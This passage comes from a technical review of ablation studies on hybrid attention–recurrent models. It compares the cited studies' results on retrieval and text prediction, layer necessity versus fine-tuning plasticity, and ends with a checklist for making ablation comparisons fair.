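| Rise in loss | Attention ablated | Recurrent layers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by retrieval | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Predicting the text of books | 1.3 | 3.7 |

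The order of the components reverses between the two rows. Each earlier study used the kind of task on which its favoured component matters most. The 1.5 in the first row also counts against the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, although without a size-matched null, some of it may come from general damage.

### Cutting the memory and leaving the layers in place

Removing a layer stops everything it does, including functions unrelated to memory. Lee and colleagues used a narrower intervention. They let every layer run normally within a text and within the question that follows, but allowed only one type of layer to carry information from the text to the question. Qwen3.5-4B normally answered 30.2% of questions correctly, compared with 20.2% when only attention could carry information and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Attention carried most of the useful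 information, but the model lost a third of its correct answers without the recurrent route. The loss was larger when the answer didn't appear word for word in the text.

Even this intervention leaves the model with a combination of memories that it never has in normal use. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* addresses this problem by combining the attention layers' keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own list of facts and an instruction about which language to use. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested by the second. Both memories came from ordinary runs, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result.

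A component can also contribute without affecting accuracy. In the memory replacement by Kale and colleagues described earlier, attention had already given the right answer a large lead, so the replacement could shift the odds without changing the answer.

Removing a component before training tests how well a model can learn without it. Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, trained small models from scratch with and without each branch. Perplexity was 240 with both branches, 239 without attention, and 315 without the recurrent branch. These are single runs of models with different numbers of parameters, and the only measure was prediction of ordinary text. They still show why ablation before training can differ from ablation afterward, since a model trained without attention can learn to compensate in a way that an already trained hybrid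 can't.

### Two meanings of an important layer

Researchers also compare architectures by asking which layers matter most. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of importance. Necessity is the rise in loss when the model skips a layer. Plasticity is how much a layer's weights change during fine-tuning, which they usually did with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They ranked each model's layers both ways and computed the rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

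In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, the correlation between a layer's necessity and how much fine-tuning changed it was negative. Early layers were the most necessary, and late layers changed most. The correlation was positive in Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and +0.54 in RWKV. It was near zero in the larger models, which were transformers with 32 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon-Mamba-7B (−0.02). Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA didn't make the transformers' correlations positive, so the fine-tuning method doesn't explain the pattern.

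The first layer might explain the negative correlation between necessity and plasticity, since it accounted for about 62% of total necessity in transformers, far more than in Mamba. But a rank correlation limits how much one layer can contribute, because it uses only the layer's place in the order. In a 28-layer model, the most necessary and least plastic layer would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.10. Abbes and colleagues recomputed the correlations without the first layer. The transformers' correlations moved towards zero but stayed negative in every model up to 14 billion parameters, while the Mamba models' correlations hardly changed.

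They also found the difference within a single model, Zamba2, which has 45 Mamba blocks and 9 attention blocks. The attention blocks make up 16.7% of the layers and account for 36.3% of the weight change under LoRA, but only 10.4% of the necessity. Because the attention blocks are spread through the network, depth is a less likely explanation here than in MambaVision.

Abbes and colleagues didn't compare a layer's necessity with the effect of a control disturbance of the same size. Part of a layer's necessity may also come from its position, because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more layers afterward. Skipping one layer also removes a larger share of Qwen3-8B (1 of 36 layers) than of the largest Mamba (1 of 64), just as a knockout window of fixed length covers different shares of models with different depths.

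In a small Mamba model, the layers that change most in fine-tuning overlap with the most necessary ones, but in a small transformer the two sets are at opposite ends of the network. Researchers choosing where to intervene therefore can't substitute one ranking for the other, and using the same ranking method on both models would pick out layers with different roles.

### Checks before comparing ablations

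1. Compute the replacement values on the same kind of input as the test. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images, they found an average content effect of +0.23 points with averages recomputed at the new size, and −0.005 with the old ones.
2. Measure how far each ablation moves the residual stream, and record what share of the network it removes. If these differ, the raw damage isn't comparable.
3. Run size-matched nulls at the same sites, using several permutations and a second kind of null. For the first block of Swin-T, one permutation gave a content effect of +1.65 points, and ten gave +0.32.
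4. Compare content effects block by block and relative to the damage, since an average can cancel large effects.
5. Ablate groups as well as single blocks, with nulls that keep the disturbances aligned. Match the groups by depth where the architecture allows it, and draw random controls from similar depths.
6. Ablate each type of component on each kind of task, and check that the scores haven't all fallen to the level of guessing.
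7. If an ablation has little effect, test the same procedure where it should have a large one. Kousar and Zia fixed the step size, $B$ and $C$ at average values in one Mamba block at a time, which cost MambaVision-T at most 0.23 points. They then fixed $B$ or $C$ alone throughout a small language Mamba, and its accuracy at copying repeated text fell from 19% to zero, so the procedure can detect a mechanism that a task depends on.
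8. Follow removal with an interchange intervention at the same site, and check that the output changes in the way the source input predicts.
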